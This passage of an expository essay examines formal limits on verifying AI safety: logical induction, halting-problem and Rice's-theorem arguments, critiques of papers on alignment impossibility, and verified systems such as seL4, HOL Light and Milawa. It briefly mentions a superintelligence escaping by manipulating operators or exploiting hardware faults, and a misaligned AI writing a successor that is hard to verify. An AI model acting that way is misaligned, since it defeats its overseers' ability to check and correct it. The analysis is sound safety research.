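T can describe the pricing program, so the market also prices sentences about its own prices. Let χ(n) be the sentence "the price of χ(n) on day n is below 80 cents". Traders who could predict that the price would be below 80 cents would know that χ(n) was true and buy it, which would push the price up. If they could predict a higher price, they would sell. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price approaches 80 cents as n grows, so closely that no efficient trader can profit from predicting which side of 80 cents it will fall on. This is like the 2013 result for L, except that a program can calculate the prices.

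Suppose φ has a low price in the market today. The self-trust theorem implies that today's price for φ, conditional on its price being above 95 cents on a specified later day, is at least about 95 cents. The error tends to zero along any efficiently generated sequence of such cases.

The condition must take effect gradually around the threshold. Suppose φ is equivalent to "the later price of φ is below 50 cents". If the later price is 50 cents or more, φ is false, so trusting that price would be a mistake. A gradual condition includes prices so close to 50 cents that the market can't reliably predict which side they will fall on.

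By Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true. The self-trust theorem avoids this limit because it concerns approximate confidence, not proof. It still doesn't solve the problem of building a safe successor. It covers a logical inductor's trust in its own later prices, which come from the same algorithm, so it gives no reason to trust a successor that uses a different one. A logical inductor also doesn't choose actions, so an agent would need a separate decision rule to set how high the price of "this is safe" must be before it acts.

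### No guarantee by any date

Changing the prices on finitely many days doesn't affect whether a sequence is a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of setting every price to 0 on day 23, and the same would be true of the first billion days. The criterion alone therefore gives an operator no reason to rely on today's price for any particular sentence.

The patient trader in the valve example may have to wait a very long time. If the proof of S(n) arrives on day 2^n, a trader that starts on day 1 gets its first four payments on days 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, and its fifth on day 2^65,536. A cleverer trader can profit sooner, but the definition of exploitation sets no deadline.

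No general method can calculate how long to wait, either. Suppose a program could compute, for each sentence, a day after which its price would stay within 0.1 of the limit. Running the algorithm until that day would give the limiting price to within 0.1. This would separate the theorems of PA from the sentences PA refutes, which no program can do. The limiting prices are therefore uncomputable, even though each day's prices are computable.

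A single day's calculation is also enormous. The algorithm searches possible sets of prices, checking each against every relevant assignment of true and false. With 100 sentences, there can be 2^100 assignments, or about 10^30. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) calls the algorithm "computable (though inefficient)", and Garrabrant and colleagues describe their account as "ultimately impractical". A faster approximation would need its own proof that the guarantees still hold.

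### Whether this fixes reasoning in advance

In one sense, logical induction fixes an AI system's reasoning in advance. Its designers choose the language, the axioms and the pricing algorithm at the start, and a mathematical proof establishes before the algorithm runs that no efficient trader will exploit it. The algorithm can revise its probabilities as it runs, but always by the same method.

But the theorem can't serve as a safety proof. A violation of "the valve never opens" happens at a particular step, and the logical induction criterion doesn't constrain any finite run. Suppose an agent opens the valve whenever the price of "opening is safe" exceeds 0.99. Setting that price to 1 on day 23 in any logical inductor would still leave a logical inductor, so the criterion can't guarantee that the agent keeps the valve shut. Designers could try to prove more about one specific pricing program,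 but they would again have to prove in some formal system that something never happens.

The guarantees also depend on the axioms being consistent. If T is inconsistent, the deductive process eventually releases a contradiction, and from that day on there are no plausible worlds. No trader can then make unlimited gains in a plausible world, so any computable sequence of prices meets the criterion.

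A system that uses a logical inductor can adopt a new axiom without replacing its reasoning method. For any sentence ψ consistent with T, the conditional probability of φ is the probability of "φ and ψ" divided by the probability of ψ, capped at 1. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that these conditional probabilities form a logical inductor for T plus ψ.

The prices also help somewhat with Turing's problem of choosing extensions. Suppose a polynomial-time program generates an endless sequence of inconsistent systems. The day-n price of "the nth system is inconsistent" approaches 1 as n grows, possibly long before anyone finds the contradiction. An algorithm that assumed consistency until it saw a contradiction wouldn't give this warning.

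However, a logical inductor over a consistent system can still make false predictions. Conditioning a logical inductor over PA on "PA is inconsistent", an axiom that is false but consistent with PA, produces another logical inductor. Its probability that the contradiction-search program for PA eventually opens the valve approaches 1. For any particular number of steps, its probability that the valve is still shut after that many steps also approaches 1, so the false prediction never conflicts with any observed result.

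## A single verifier for every AI system: the undecidability results

Gödel machines, tiling agents and logical inductors evaluate their own reasoning, whereas oversight proposals give that job to a separate program, a verifier. The most ambitious version is a single verifier, written once and used on every AI system. Turing's 1936 work on the halting problem implies that no verifier can be right about every program. Several recent papers draw much stronger conclusions from this, including that nobody can ever certify a general AI system as safe, but most of these conclusions don't follow.

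### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops on that input. Suppose a program H could do this. Someone could then write a program D that takes the code of any program p and uses H to check whether p stops when given its own code. D runs forever if H's answer is yes, and stops if it is no. When D is given its own code, H's answer is about D itself, and D does the opposite. H is wrong either way, so no such program exists.

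In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to properties that depend only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, such as "gives a correct dose for every patient". By Rice's theorem, if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it has the property.

The proof, which Gumbau Mezquita reproduces, turns each halting question into a question about the property. Let E be a program that runs forever on every input, and suppose E lacks the property while another program, Q, has it. For any program p and input w, we can write a new program that first runs p on w and then does whatever Q would do. If p stops on w, the new program computes the same thing as Q, so it has the property. If p never stops, the new program never outputs anything, so it lacks the property, as E does. An algorithm that recognised the property would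 therefore solve the halting problem. If E has the property, the same argument works with a Q that lacks it.

Rice's theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself. A computer can easily check that a program has fewer than 100 lines, or that it contains no instruction to open the valve.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues applied this reasoning to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021). For any program p and input w, one can write a program that runs p on w and then does something harmful. If running p does no harm in itself, the new program is harmful exactly when p halts on w. An algorithm that could tell whether any given program does harm would therefore solve the halting problem. The contradiction-search program is one example, where p looks for a proof of 0 = 1 in T and the harm is opening the valve.

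The paper's title goes further than this argument supports. Containment only requires keeping harmful programs from running, not a correct verdict on every program. A sound verifier does this even if it also refuses some safe programs. A superintelligent system might still get out by manipulating its operators or exploiting a hardware fault, but those risks are unrelated to the halting problem.

### What the theorems leave open

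Writers on AI often run together three claims:

- No verifier gives the right answer for every program.
- Every sound formal system fails to prove the safety of some safe program.
- Nobody can prove the safety of the particular program that a team has designed.

The halting argument shows that no verifier is right about every program, and a similar limit on formal systems follows. Suppose a sound system T could prove the safety of every program that never opens the valve. One could then test any program by running it while listing T's theorems. Eventually, either the program would open the valve or a proof that it never will would appear in the list. This procedure would determine whether any given program ever opens the valve, which no algorithm can do, so there must be a safe program whose safety T cannot prove.

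A team may still be able to prove its own program safe. Every verifier is wrong about some program, but which one depends on the verifier. For any given program, some verifier gives the right answer, because one that approves everything is right about every safe program and one that rejects everything is right about every unsafe program. Those two verifiers are useless, but they show that only an infinite class of questions can be undecidable, never a single question. Showing that T can't prove a particular program safe requires an argument about that program, such as the one Gödel's second theorem provides for the contradiction-search program.

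### Proof-carrying code

Proof-carrying code, which the computer scientists George Necula and Peter Lee developed in the 1990s, takes advantage of this gap. Whoever supplies a program also supplies a proof that it obeys the recipient's safety rules. The recipient runs a small checker on the proof and rejects the program if any step is wrong. The recipient doesn't need to trust the supplier or any AI system that helped find the proof.

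A supplier who can't prove that a safe program obeys a rule such as "never open the valve" can add a guard that intercepts every instruction to open the valve and stops the program instead. The proof that the guarded program obeys the rule is short, because it depends only on the guard. If the original program was safe, the guard never acts, so the guarded program does exactly what the original did, with a slight delay. The theorems therefore rule out proofs for some safe programs, but each of those programs has a provably safe equivalent as long as a guard can intercept the forbidden action.

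Guards can't enforce every requirement. A guard can block a command to a valve, but "never harm anyone" doesn't correspond to any list of commands. Guards also can't enforce a requirement such as "eventually answer every request", because stopping a program doesn't make it answer. The theorems are more restrictive for this kind of requirement. For any sound T, we can list the programs that T proves will answer every input. Another program can take a number n, run the nth program on that list with input n, and add 1 to the result. This program always gives an answer, but its results differ from those of every program on the list. T therefore can't prove that it always answers, and rewriting the program without changing its results doesn't help.

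Gumbau Mezquita counts proof-carrying code as a sacrifice, because an AI system under this rule can't take a safe action if the proof is longer than the checker allows. This is a real limitation on what the AI can do if it has to prove each action safe by predicting its consequences, but it doesn't make the approved actions any less safe.

### Machines that always stop

Another response is to avoid the halting problem by building only machines that halt, as Melo and colleagues proposed in *Machines That Halt Resolve the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2025). As Gumbau Mezquita describes it, AI systems would have finitely many configurations and be guaranteed to stop, so in principle somebody could check everything they might do.

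Designers can easily guarantee that a program halts by adding a counter that stops it after a million steps, or by using a programming language in which the number of repetitions of every loop is fixed before the loop starts. But halting isn't enough to make safety decidable if there is no limit on the inputs. Consider a program that takes a number n, checks the first n candidate proofs in T, opens the valve if one of them proves 0 = 1, and then stops. It stops for every n, but it is safe for every n only if T is consistent, so a consistent T can't prove it safe. The finite limit on configurations and inputs is what makes the question decidable.

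That limit also has to apply to the system's entire run. A controller that makes one decision per second may stop after each decision, but if it keeps any memory between them, its decisions form one long computation. With 300 bits of memory it has 2^300 possible states, or about 10^90, which is more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. Checking them one by one is possible only in principle, so the designers still need a proof that covers many states at once.

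Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a verifier can check one finite system, but objects that a self-modifying AI may turn into any other finite system, so the verifier has to cover them all. He then appeals to Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no machine can list all the first-order sentences that are true in every finite structure. A finite structure is a finite set of objects with some relations between them.

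The proof again starts from the halting problem. For any Turing machine M, one can write a sentence φ that describes a complete record of a run of M that ends in a halt. The objects are moments and positions on the tape, and the relations specify M's state, where it is reading and which symbol each position contains at each moment. Some finite structure makes φ true exactly if M halts, so not-φ is true in every finite structure exactly if M runs forever. If a machine could list all the sentences true in every finite structure, one could solve the halting problem by running M and watching the list until either M halted or not-φ appeared.

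This rules out a method that works for every specification. A team with one specification can often prove it for all finite cases together. For example, a short proof by induction shows that a sorting program correctly orders lists of every length. The reply to Melo and colleagues therefore works only if the AI's successors could be anything. If the rule for accepting changes restricts the successors, a proof only has to cover those the rule allows.

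Gumbau Mezquita adds that checking even one finite system can be PSPACE-hard, or at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems take far too long to solve. He gives the example of chess, which has about 10^44 positions. But hardness results describe how difficulty grows over an infinite family of problems, so they don't classify a game on a single fixed board as hard or easy. The difficulty also depends on the question. Determining who wins from the starting position may take an enormous search, but it is possible to prove that a program never makes an illegal move if it checks each move against the rules first.

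### Predicting the next version

Gumbau Mezquita treats self-modification as a computable rule that turns the code of one version of a system into the code of the next. He calls a property preserved for a version if that version and its successor both have it or both lack it. He proves that, under three conditions, no algorithm can determine for every program whether the property is preserved. First, the rule's effect must depend only on what the program computes. Second, a program that never outputs anything must lack the property, and so must its successor. Third, at least one program with the property must have a successor without it.

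The proof is short and correct. Under these conditions, being preserved is a property of what a program computes, and only some programs have it, so Rice's theorem applies.

He concludes that no algorithm can determine whether the next version of a system will be safe, even if the current version is known to be safe. This doesn't follow, as his own example shows. The property in the example is "gives an answer for every input", and the rule produces a successor that runs forever on every input except possibly 0. No successor has the property, so an algorithm that always outputs "no" is always right. The theorem still holds for this rule because an algorithm that determines preservation must also handle programs not known to have the property.

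He also wrongly concludes that lasting certification is available only for systems whose behaviour eventually stops changing, which he identifies with narrow AI. A counterexample keeps the same property but has each version give the previous version's answer plus 2, unless the previous version answers 1 for input 0, in which case the new version runs forever on every input. This rule meets all the conditions of the theorem. If the first version answers 0 for every input, the next always answers 2, the one after that 4, and so on. The behaviour never stops changing, but a simple induction proves that every version answers every input.

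Some rules for self-modification are unpredictable. Suppose each version outputs a number, and its successor runs the program with that code number and opens the valve if that program halts. A version that only outputs a number is safe, but predicting whether its successor is safe amounts to solving the halting problem. Designers can avoid such rules, for example by accepting a new version only if it comes with a proof in T that it will never open the valve, and by keeping the proof checker outside the part that the system can rewrite. The designers have to accept T's consistency themselves, but they don't have to predict which versions the system will propose.

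### Supervisors of supervisors

Some proposals use one AI system to oversee another, as in debate, where two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a judge. Gumbau Mezquita argues that these proposals only move the problem to the supervisor. He says a supervisor that can check everything a general AI does must be a general AI itself, so it needs its own supervisor, and the last supervisor in any finite chain is left uncertified.

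His proof assumes that every supervisor can modify itself and run any computation. A proof checker needs neither ability and can be a short, fixed program that always stops. It can still confirm facts about far more powerful programs, because even a proof about those programs is a finite text. With proof-carrying code, the tower ends at the checker and the people who accept its axioms and specification. His proof also applies a theorem about all programs to each supervisor separately, but undecidability for the whole class implies nothing about any single supervisor.

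His argument against weak supervisors is that any verifier that finishes in finite time can examine only a limited part of a system's behaviour, so the system can misbehave elsewhere. This is true of a verifier that only runs tests, but one that reads code can cover infinitely many inputs at once, for instance by confirming that no instruction opens the valve. A tower built from debate and similar methods does have an uncertified top, but because those methods lack proofs of this kind, not because of the halting problem.

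Testing alone cannot avoid the problem he describes. He constructs a sequence of versions, each of which behaves correctly on the inputs tested at that stage and incorrectly on all others, so every version passes its tests but none is safe. In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) proves a similar result for a single system. For any finite set of tests, some system passes them all and fails catastrophically on another input.

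### Soundness, completeness and speed

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, combines the limits of testing with the difficulty of computation. The paper counts a system as aligned if its alignment score is high enough. Agarwal's "trilemma" is that when alignment depends on behaviour over an unlimited range of inputs, no verifier can be all three of sound, complete and tractable. A tractable verifier is one whose running time is bounded by a polynomial in the size of the system.

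The computational half of the argument uses Rice's theorem, which rules out a verifier that is both sound and complete for systems that can run any program. Agarwal acknowledges that deployed language models aren't strictly such systems, because their context windows and numerical precision are limited. For these models, the paper relies on a 2017 result by Katz and colleagues, who showed that checking a property is NP-complete for networks of simple units that output their weighted input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but no known method finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

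The other half concerns evidence. A fast verifier can test only finitely many inputs, and two systems may give the same output on all of them even though only one is aligned. Agarwal's example is a system that takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than a threshold θ. It counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only when x is between those two numbers, so tests on other inputs can't distinguish them.

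But Agarwal defines a verifier as a procedure that receives the system itself, including its parameters. Such a verifier can read θ and compare it with 0.05, a check that is sound, complete and very fast. Even testing works well here if the verifier knows the specification. A single test at x = 0.05 outputs 1 exactly if θ is below 0.05, so the only aligned system it fails to identify is the one with θ exactly 0.05. The evidence half of the trilemma therefore holds only for verifiers that can't look inside the system and don't know where the boundary lies when they choose their tests.

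Agarwal's experiment also shows the value of analysing a network's internal calculations. The network had two inputs and 32 hidden units, and the property to verify was that its output was at least 0.5 throughout a square region of inputs. A method called interval bound propagation passes a whole range of inputs through the network, layer by layer, and calculates bounds on the output. It verified the property for squares covering up to 49% of the region and was inconclusive from 64% upwards. Each successful verification covered infinitely many inputs without testing any individually, although Agarwal presents the results as confirmation of the limit on finite evidence. The method was inconclusive on larger squares because its bounds were loose. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, treating the two terms of x − x separately gives bounds of −1 and 1, although the answer is always 0. Dividing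 the region into smaller squares gives tighter bounds. The network was also only 95% accurate, so the property may not have held everywhere, in which case no sound method could have verified it for the whole region.

Agarwal shows that a verifier can have any two of the three properties. Exhaustive solvers can be sound and complete but slow, and bound propagation is sound and fast but incomplete. A sound and fast verifier may be enough for oversight, and its usefulness would then depend on how much of the system's real range of inputs its approval covers.

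### The Alignment Trap

Yao claims to show that AI alignment is mathematically impossible. One of the argument's five "pillars" is that verifying safety is coNP-complete. This means that one bad input is enough to show that a system is unsafe, but nobody knows a fast general method for confirming that there are no bad inputs. The proof takes any formula with m true-or-false variables and builds a system that acts safely on an m-bit input if that input makes the formula true, and unsafely otherwise. The system is perfectly safe exactly if the formula is true for all 2^m inputs. A fast verifier for every such system would therefore give a fast method for checking whether any formula is always true, and computer scientists believe no such method exists.

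Yao extends the result to systems that may make some errors, but only if the permitted error rate is below 2^(−m), where m is the number of input bits. This is the error rate when exactly one input is bad. The paper argues that powerful AI systems need an error rate of at most one in a billion, and wrongly places that rate within the intractable range for any sufficiently complex system. With 30 or more bits of input, 2^(−m) is less than one in a billion, so the proof doesn't cover that rate. The proof does cover it for inputs of 29 bits or fewer, but then there are at most about 537 million possible inputs, and a computer can try them all. For larger inputs, three billion random tests without a failure would give about 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a billion, provided the tests resemble real use.

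Hardness results of this kind concern the worst possible system that someone could give the verifier. Yao defends the focus on the worst case by pointing out that a capable AI searches for the unusual situations in which its safeguards fail. That is a good reason to require safety for the worst possible input, which a proof already covers. It applies to the worst possible system only if someone designs a system to be hard to verify, for instance if a misaligned AI writes its own successor. In that case, a sound verifier that runs out of time can decline to approve the system.

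Yao's argument also relies on the claim that safe networks have "measure zero", meaning that they take up no volume in the space of possible weights, so training would almost never find one. Yao counts a network as safe if the boundary where its behaviour becomes unsafe is at least a distance ε from every input, and argues that an arbitrarily small change to the weights can always bring the boundary closer than ε. This is false whenever the distance starts out greater than ε, because by Yao's own account the distance changes continuously with the weights. Consider a network with one weight w that opens the valve if w times x is greater than 1, where x is between 0 and 1. With w = 0.5 the boundary is at x = 2, and changing w to 0.51 only moves it to about 1.96. Every weight from 0 to 0.9 keeps the valve shut and the boundary more than 0.1 from every input, so for ε = 0.1 the safe weights include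 a range of positive length.

Yao's own simulation is also hard to reconcile with the claim. Of 50,000 random linear systems, 186 (0.372%) had less than a 1% probability of causing harm. This standard is looser than the theorem's, but the result shows that such systems are rare, not that they have no volume. Another theorem, that training paths almost never reach a perfectly safe system, assumes that the set of safe systems is extremely thin.

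### A verifier that people trust

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once. A system is accurate if every answer it gives is correct, though it may answer "don't know". It is trusted if people assume it is accurate. It reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving each problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. The theorem applies even to a verifier whose only task is to judge programs.

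The version of the theorem about harmful programs has the simplest proof. Let A be an accurate verifier that always finishes and does no harm itself. Let D be a program that runs A on D's own code and opens the valve if and only if A answers "safe". If A gave that answer, D would open the valve and A would be wrong. Since A is accurate, it never answers "safe" about D, and D leaves the valve shut. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can use this argument to prove that D is safe, but A can't give the correct answer. To cover systems that may run forever or answer at random, Panigrahy and Sharan use a more elaborate program that takes a record of one of A's runs as input.

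As in Putnam's reply to Lucas, the human's advantage comes entirely from the assumption that the system can be trusted, and by the paper's definition this trust may rest on tests or be mistaken. People face the same limitation. If a program opens the valve only when an engineer named Maria declares it safe, and Maria never makes a false statement, then she can't declare it safe, although her colleagues can prove that it is. Maria therefore doesn't reason at human level by the same standard. Panigrahy and Sharan distinguish their result from the Lucas–Penrose argument and say they aren't arguing that human reasoning is generally superior.

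D matters very little to designers. It does nothing to the valve, and A can approve a program that does nothing. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that the result concerns the worst case, and that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

They also prove a result for questions with a time limit, which bears on the proposal to build only machines that halt. For any number of steps N, there is a program that doesn't stop within N steps, and anyone who trusts A can prove this briefly. The program runs A on the question of whether the program itself will stop within N steps, and stops at once if A answers "no". If A gave that answer much before step N, the program would stop in time and A would be wrong. A therefore has to answer "don't know" or take almost N steps, about as long as running the program would take. So an accurate verifier may have no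 faster method, even for a finite question that certainly has an answer.

Replacing certainty with probability doesn't remove the problem either. In another of their theorems, A may give a different answer each time it runs. Unless A always answers "don't know", the probability that it answers "halts" must be within 0.25 of the probability that the program really halts. They construct a program that repeatedly runs A on the program's own code to estimate whether A answers "halts" more than half the time, and then tends to do the opposite. A can meet the requirement only by always answering "don't know", even though the program halts with a probability of at least 0.99.

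Panigrahy and Sharan note that a new verifier could solve the problem A can't, but it would have a problem of its own that it couldn't solve, much as each system in Turing's progression has its own unprovable consistency sentence. Two verifiers could each approve the program that defeats the other, but a program that runs both on its own code, and opens the valve if either approves it, would defeat the pair.

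## The seL4 kernel and self-checking proof assistants: what has been verified

A team can still prove its own program correct despite the undecidability results, and the best-known example for a real, widely useful program is seL4. seL4 is a kernel, the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware and keeps other programs apart. As a microkernel, it does only the most basic jobs, such as dividing up memory, passing messages between programs and checking permissions. In 2009 a group in Sydney completed a machine-checked proof that seL4's C code always behaves as its specification allows.

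### Proof by refinement

*seL4* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2010) describes a proof that the kernel's C code refines an abstract specification, meaning the code can do only what the specification allows.

Suppose the specification keeps a set of programs that may open a valve, while the C code stores a table with one bit for each program. The table matches the set if a program's bit is 1 exactly when that program is in the set. The proof shows that they match when the kernel starts. It also shows that if they match before a call to the kernel, the C code's change to the table corresponds to a change the specification permits to the set, and they match afterwards. By induction, they match after any number of calls. Therefore, if the specification never lets an unlisted program open the valve, the C code never does either.

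The specification can leave choices open, such as which of several waiting programs runs next, and the code may then implement any of the options. Such a description is far from C, so the team put a more detailed specification in between. Klein, Derrin and Elphinstone (2009) explain in *Experience Report* that they wrote this layer in Haskell, a programming language that can be run and is close enough to mathematics for a theorem prover to reason about.

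The team carried out the proof in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant related to HOL4. Its logic contains arithmetic, so there are true never-statements that it can't prove, but the team could use it to prove that seL4 never departs from its specification. Unlike the contradiction-search program, which was built to resist proof, seL4 was designed to make the proof tractable, as Klein, Andronick and colleagues discuss in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*.

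### What the proof cost and what it assumed

The seL4 kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it. The original proof covered 7,500 lines of the C and left out the assembly code and the code that starts the kernel. It took 200,000 lines of proof script, or about 27 for each verified line of C. People wrote the script, and the proof assistant Isabelle checked it. Design, documentation, programming and proof together took about 25 person-years, including research and the development of new tools.

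The 2010 account assumes that the compiler, assembly code, start-up code and hardware are correct. A compiler bug could therefore have turned correct C into incorrect machine code. The team later removed the assumption about the compiler by proving that the kernel's binary code correctly implements the C. This proof covers the particular binary that the compiler produced, so the team did not have to verify the compiler, which is a much larger program than the kernel.

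The later work also includes proofs that the kernel enforces access control and restricts the flow of information between programs. Secrecy needs a separate proof because refinement alone doesn't preserve it. Suppose the specification allows the kernel to leave any number in an unused register. C code that always leaves another program's password there is a correct refinement, since the password is one of the permitted numbers. Each run satisfies the specification, so the leak shows up only when one compares runs with different passwords.

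Even the information-flow proof covers only what the formal model describes, and the model doesn't include how long operations take. A program can time its own memory accesses to work out which parts of a shared cache another program has been using. Such timing channels can leak a secret without violating any theorem about seL4. Extending proofs of this kind to physical systems would add a model of the physical world to the assumptions.

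When the kernel changes, the proof has to change too. Isabelle can rerun the proof script automatically, and the proof fails at any step that no longer holds. People then have to repair either the code or the proof. Trustworthy Systems' *A Formally Correct Operating System Kernel* reports extending the 2009 proof to several hardware platforms, many new kernel features and some of the software that runs on the kernel. So "verified in advance" has meant verifying the kernel again before each new version, with people deciding each time what the specification should require. This takes a lot of effort, but it has worked for a kernel in active development, and I think it is a better model for AI systems than a proof that nobody expects to revise.

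### Where bugs remained in verified systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues looked for bugs in three research prototypes that already had machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data on several servers, and it is hard to write programs that keep the copies consistent when messages get lost or machines crash.

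The researchers spent more than eight months on the search. They read the code and specifications, fed the systems faulty network traffic and file operations, and checked whether a bug in one system also occurred in the others. They found 16 bugs:

- 11 were in the "shim" layer, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk.
- 3 were in the tools around the verifier. Two of these could make the tools accept an incorrect program.
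- 2 were in specifications, one of which failed to guarantee that the system would carry out a request exactly once.

None of the bugs the researchers found was in the protocols that the proofs covered, although they had searched specifically for protocol bugs. They contrast this with mature unverified systems, where such bugs are common.

One of the Verdi bugs let a client inject commands by asking to look up a key whose name contained a line break followed by the text of another request. The server treated this as two requests, and later clients received answers meant for somebody else. The verified code correctly processed every request it received, but the shim had given it a request that nobody had made. In Chapar, the proof relied on an algorithm that requires a reliable network, while the shim used a network protocol that can lose and duplicate messages.

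The faulty interface code was typically only a few hundred lines long, a tiny part of what the proofs assumed to be correct. This is encouraging in one respect, because testers know where to look. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing tool focused on these interfaces, and it detected 13 of the 16 bugs. But the sample is small, and they did not look for bugs in the operating system, the hardware or the core of the verifier, so the study can't show that those parts are safe to trust.

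### The small kernel of a proof assistant

A proof of 200,000 lines gives little assurance if the program that checked it is faulty. A proof assistant such as Isabelle is itself a large program with many routines for finding proofs, any of which could contain a mistake.

The usual remedy, which Robin Milner introduced in the LCF system in the 1970s, is to let only a small part of the program create theorems. This part is also called a kernel, but it is unrelated to operating system kernels. It defines theorems as a data type and provides one function for each axiom and rule of inference. The programming language prevents all other code from creating objects of that type. A search routine can therefore be complicated or badly written, because the kernel does not create a theorem from an invalid step. Some assistants instead write out the complete proof so that a separate small program can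 check it.

*Towards self-verification of HOL Light* (Harrison, 2006) concerns one of the smallest proof-assistant kernels. It has about 400 lines of code and ten rules of inference, to which the system adds three mathematical axioms. The kernel is fixed, but people can freely change the routines that search for proofs. This division makes it reasonable to accept proofs from an AI system that nobody understands, as in proof-carrying code, but trust in those proofs then depends heavily on the 400 lines being correct.

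### HOL Light and a stronger axiom

Harrison wanted to prove that HOL Light's kernel never proves a contradiction. By the second incompleteness theorem, HOL can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, so he proved two related results instead. He used HOL with an extra axiom to prove that ordinary HOL is consistent, and ordinary HOL to prove that HOL without its axiom of infinity is consistent.

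Both proofs build a model, a collection of sets in which every rule of the logic preserves truth. Without the axiom of infinity, the basic type of individuals can have a single member. There are only two truth values, and the set of functions between two finite sets is finite, so every type is finite. All the types together fit inside one infinite set, which exists in ordinary HOL.

The axiom of infinity requires an infinite set of individuals, such as the natural numbers. HOL also has a type for sets of numbers, another for sets of those sets, and so on, each larger than the last. HOL can't prove that any one set is large enough to hold them all. Harrison's extra axiom provides a set that is larger than the natural numbers and larger than the power set of any smaller set. Ordinary set theory proves that such a set exists, so few mathematicians would object to the axiom.

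Someone who doubts HOL has no reason to trust HOL plus a stronger axiom, and Harrison acknowledges that the results can be regarded as pointless. He argues, however, that real bugs in these systems seldom concern infinite sets. Almost all the implementation errors in HOL Light and its relatives involved renaming variables. For example, a function might ignore its input x and return the value of a different variable, also called x but with another type. If a substitution gives both variables the same type and the code fails to rename one, the function wrongly returns its own input. Such a mistake leads to a contradiction with or without the axiom of infinity, so the proof about the weaker logic would expose it.

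The argument is also circular, because a bug in HOL Light could have let through a false proof of its own correctness. Harrison thought it unlikely that a bug nobody had met elsewhere would appear in this proof, and HOL Light can also export its proofs for Isabelle/HOL to check. Harrison's work left out the rules for introducing definitions, and it verified a hand-made model of the code, not the running program. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) built on his formalisation in their work on agents.

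The omitted rules can matter. In 2015 Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu derived a contradiction in Isabelle/HOL, the system behind the seL4 proof, from two definitions that refer to each other. One defines a type whose members are "true" and the truth value of a statement c. The other defines c to mean that this type has more than one member. If c is true, the type has only one member, so c is false. If c is false, the type has two members, so c is true. Isabelle's check for circular definitions missed this one because the circle passed through a type. In a post to the Isabelle mailing list, Kubota stresses that this was a flaw in the logical kernel, not a programming trick. Researchers have since produced a machine-checked proof that HOL with this style of definition is consistent.

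### Milawa's ladder of checkers

Jared Davis's theorem prover Milawa starts with a very simple proof checker that accepts only proofs written out in full. Such proofs are far too long for most purposes, so Milawa replaces the checker with a more powerful one and repeats this up to an eleventh level, which can apply whole search strategies as a single step. According to Davis's summary on the Milawa project page, each checker verifies the next.

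In *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, Davis and Myreen (2015) explain that Milawa's current proof checker can be replaced only after it accepts a proof of a "fidelity claim" about the new one. The claim is that every formula the new checker accepts has a full proof that the original checker would accept. To establish this for a search strategy, Davis wrote a slow version that produces the full proof, then proved that this version always succeeds.

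The fidelity claim concludes that a formula has a proof, not that it is true, so Löb's theorem doesn't prevent a system from proving such a claim about another checker. This makes the step different from the similar-looking one that defeated the tiling agents. Payor's solution to the chocolate problem uses the same idea. The checkers therefore have the same logical strength at every level, and the ladder could go on forever. The eleventh checker accepts shorter proofs, but no formula that the first couldn't also accept given enough time and space.

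Because of the second incompleteness theorem, Milawa can't prove that its original logic, at the lowest level, is sound. Consistency alone wouldn't make the later levels trustworthy. If the original system were Peano arithmetic plus the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent", it would prove that every formula has a proof. It would then accept the fidelity claim for any new checker, even one that approves every formula, and the next level would accept 0 = 1 as a theorem.

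Davis and Myreen ruled this out using HOL4, a separate proof assistant with a stronger logic. They proved that Milawa's logic is sound, that the 1,700 lines of its kernel follow that logic, and that a purpose-built system for running the kernel executes it correctly. That system contains 8,200 lines of verified machine code. Their final theorem is that the kernel never proves a false statement, however anyone uses the replacement mechanism. The result still requires trusting HOL4, a mathematical description of the processor, the processor itself, and a 200-line unverified program that sets aside memory at the start.

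This theorem is still the most complete answer in these cases to the question of who checks the checker. It also covers a form of self-modification, since it applies in advance to replacements that nobody has written yet, as long as they stay within the original logic.

### Lean4Lean

Lean is a proof assistant and programming language that many mathematicians now use. Lean 4 checks proofs with a kernel written in C++. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a second checker, written in Lean itself so that people can use Lean to prove things about it. It can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, in about 59 minutes, compared with 45 for the original kernel.

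Carneiro had earlier shown that Lean is consistent if set theory with any finite number of inaccessible cardinals is consistent. Inaccessible cardinals are sets too large for ordinary set theory to prove that they exist. Lean 4 then added features that the earlier proof didn't cover, and these introduced some soundness bugs. Carneiro also found an error in his earlier work that affected a proof that any two types of the same expression are equal, and he now lists this claim as a conjecture. The consistency result still holds because it can be proved another way, but proving that the checker works correctly requires some form of the conjecture.

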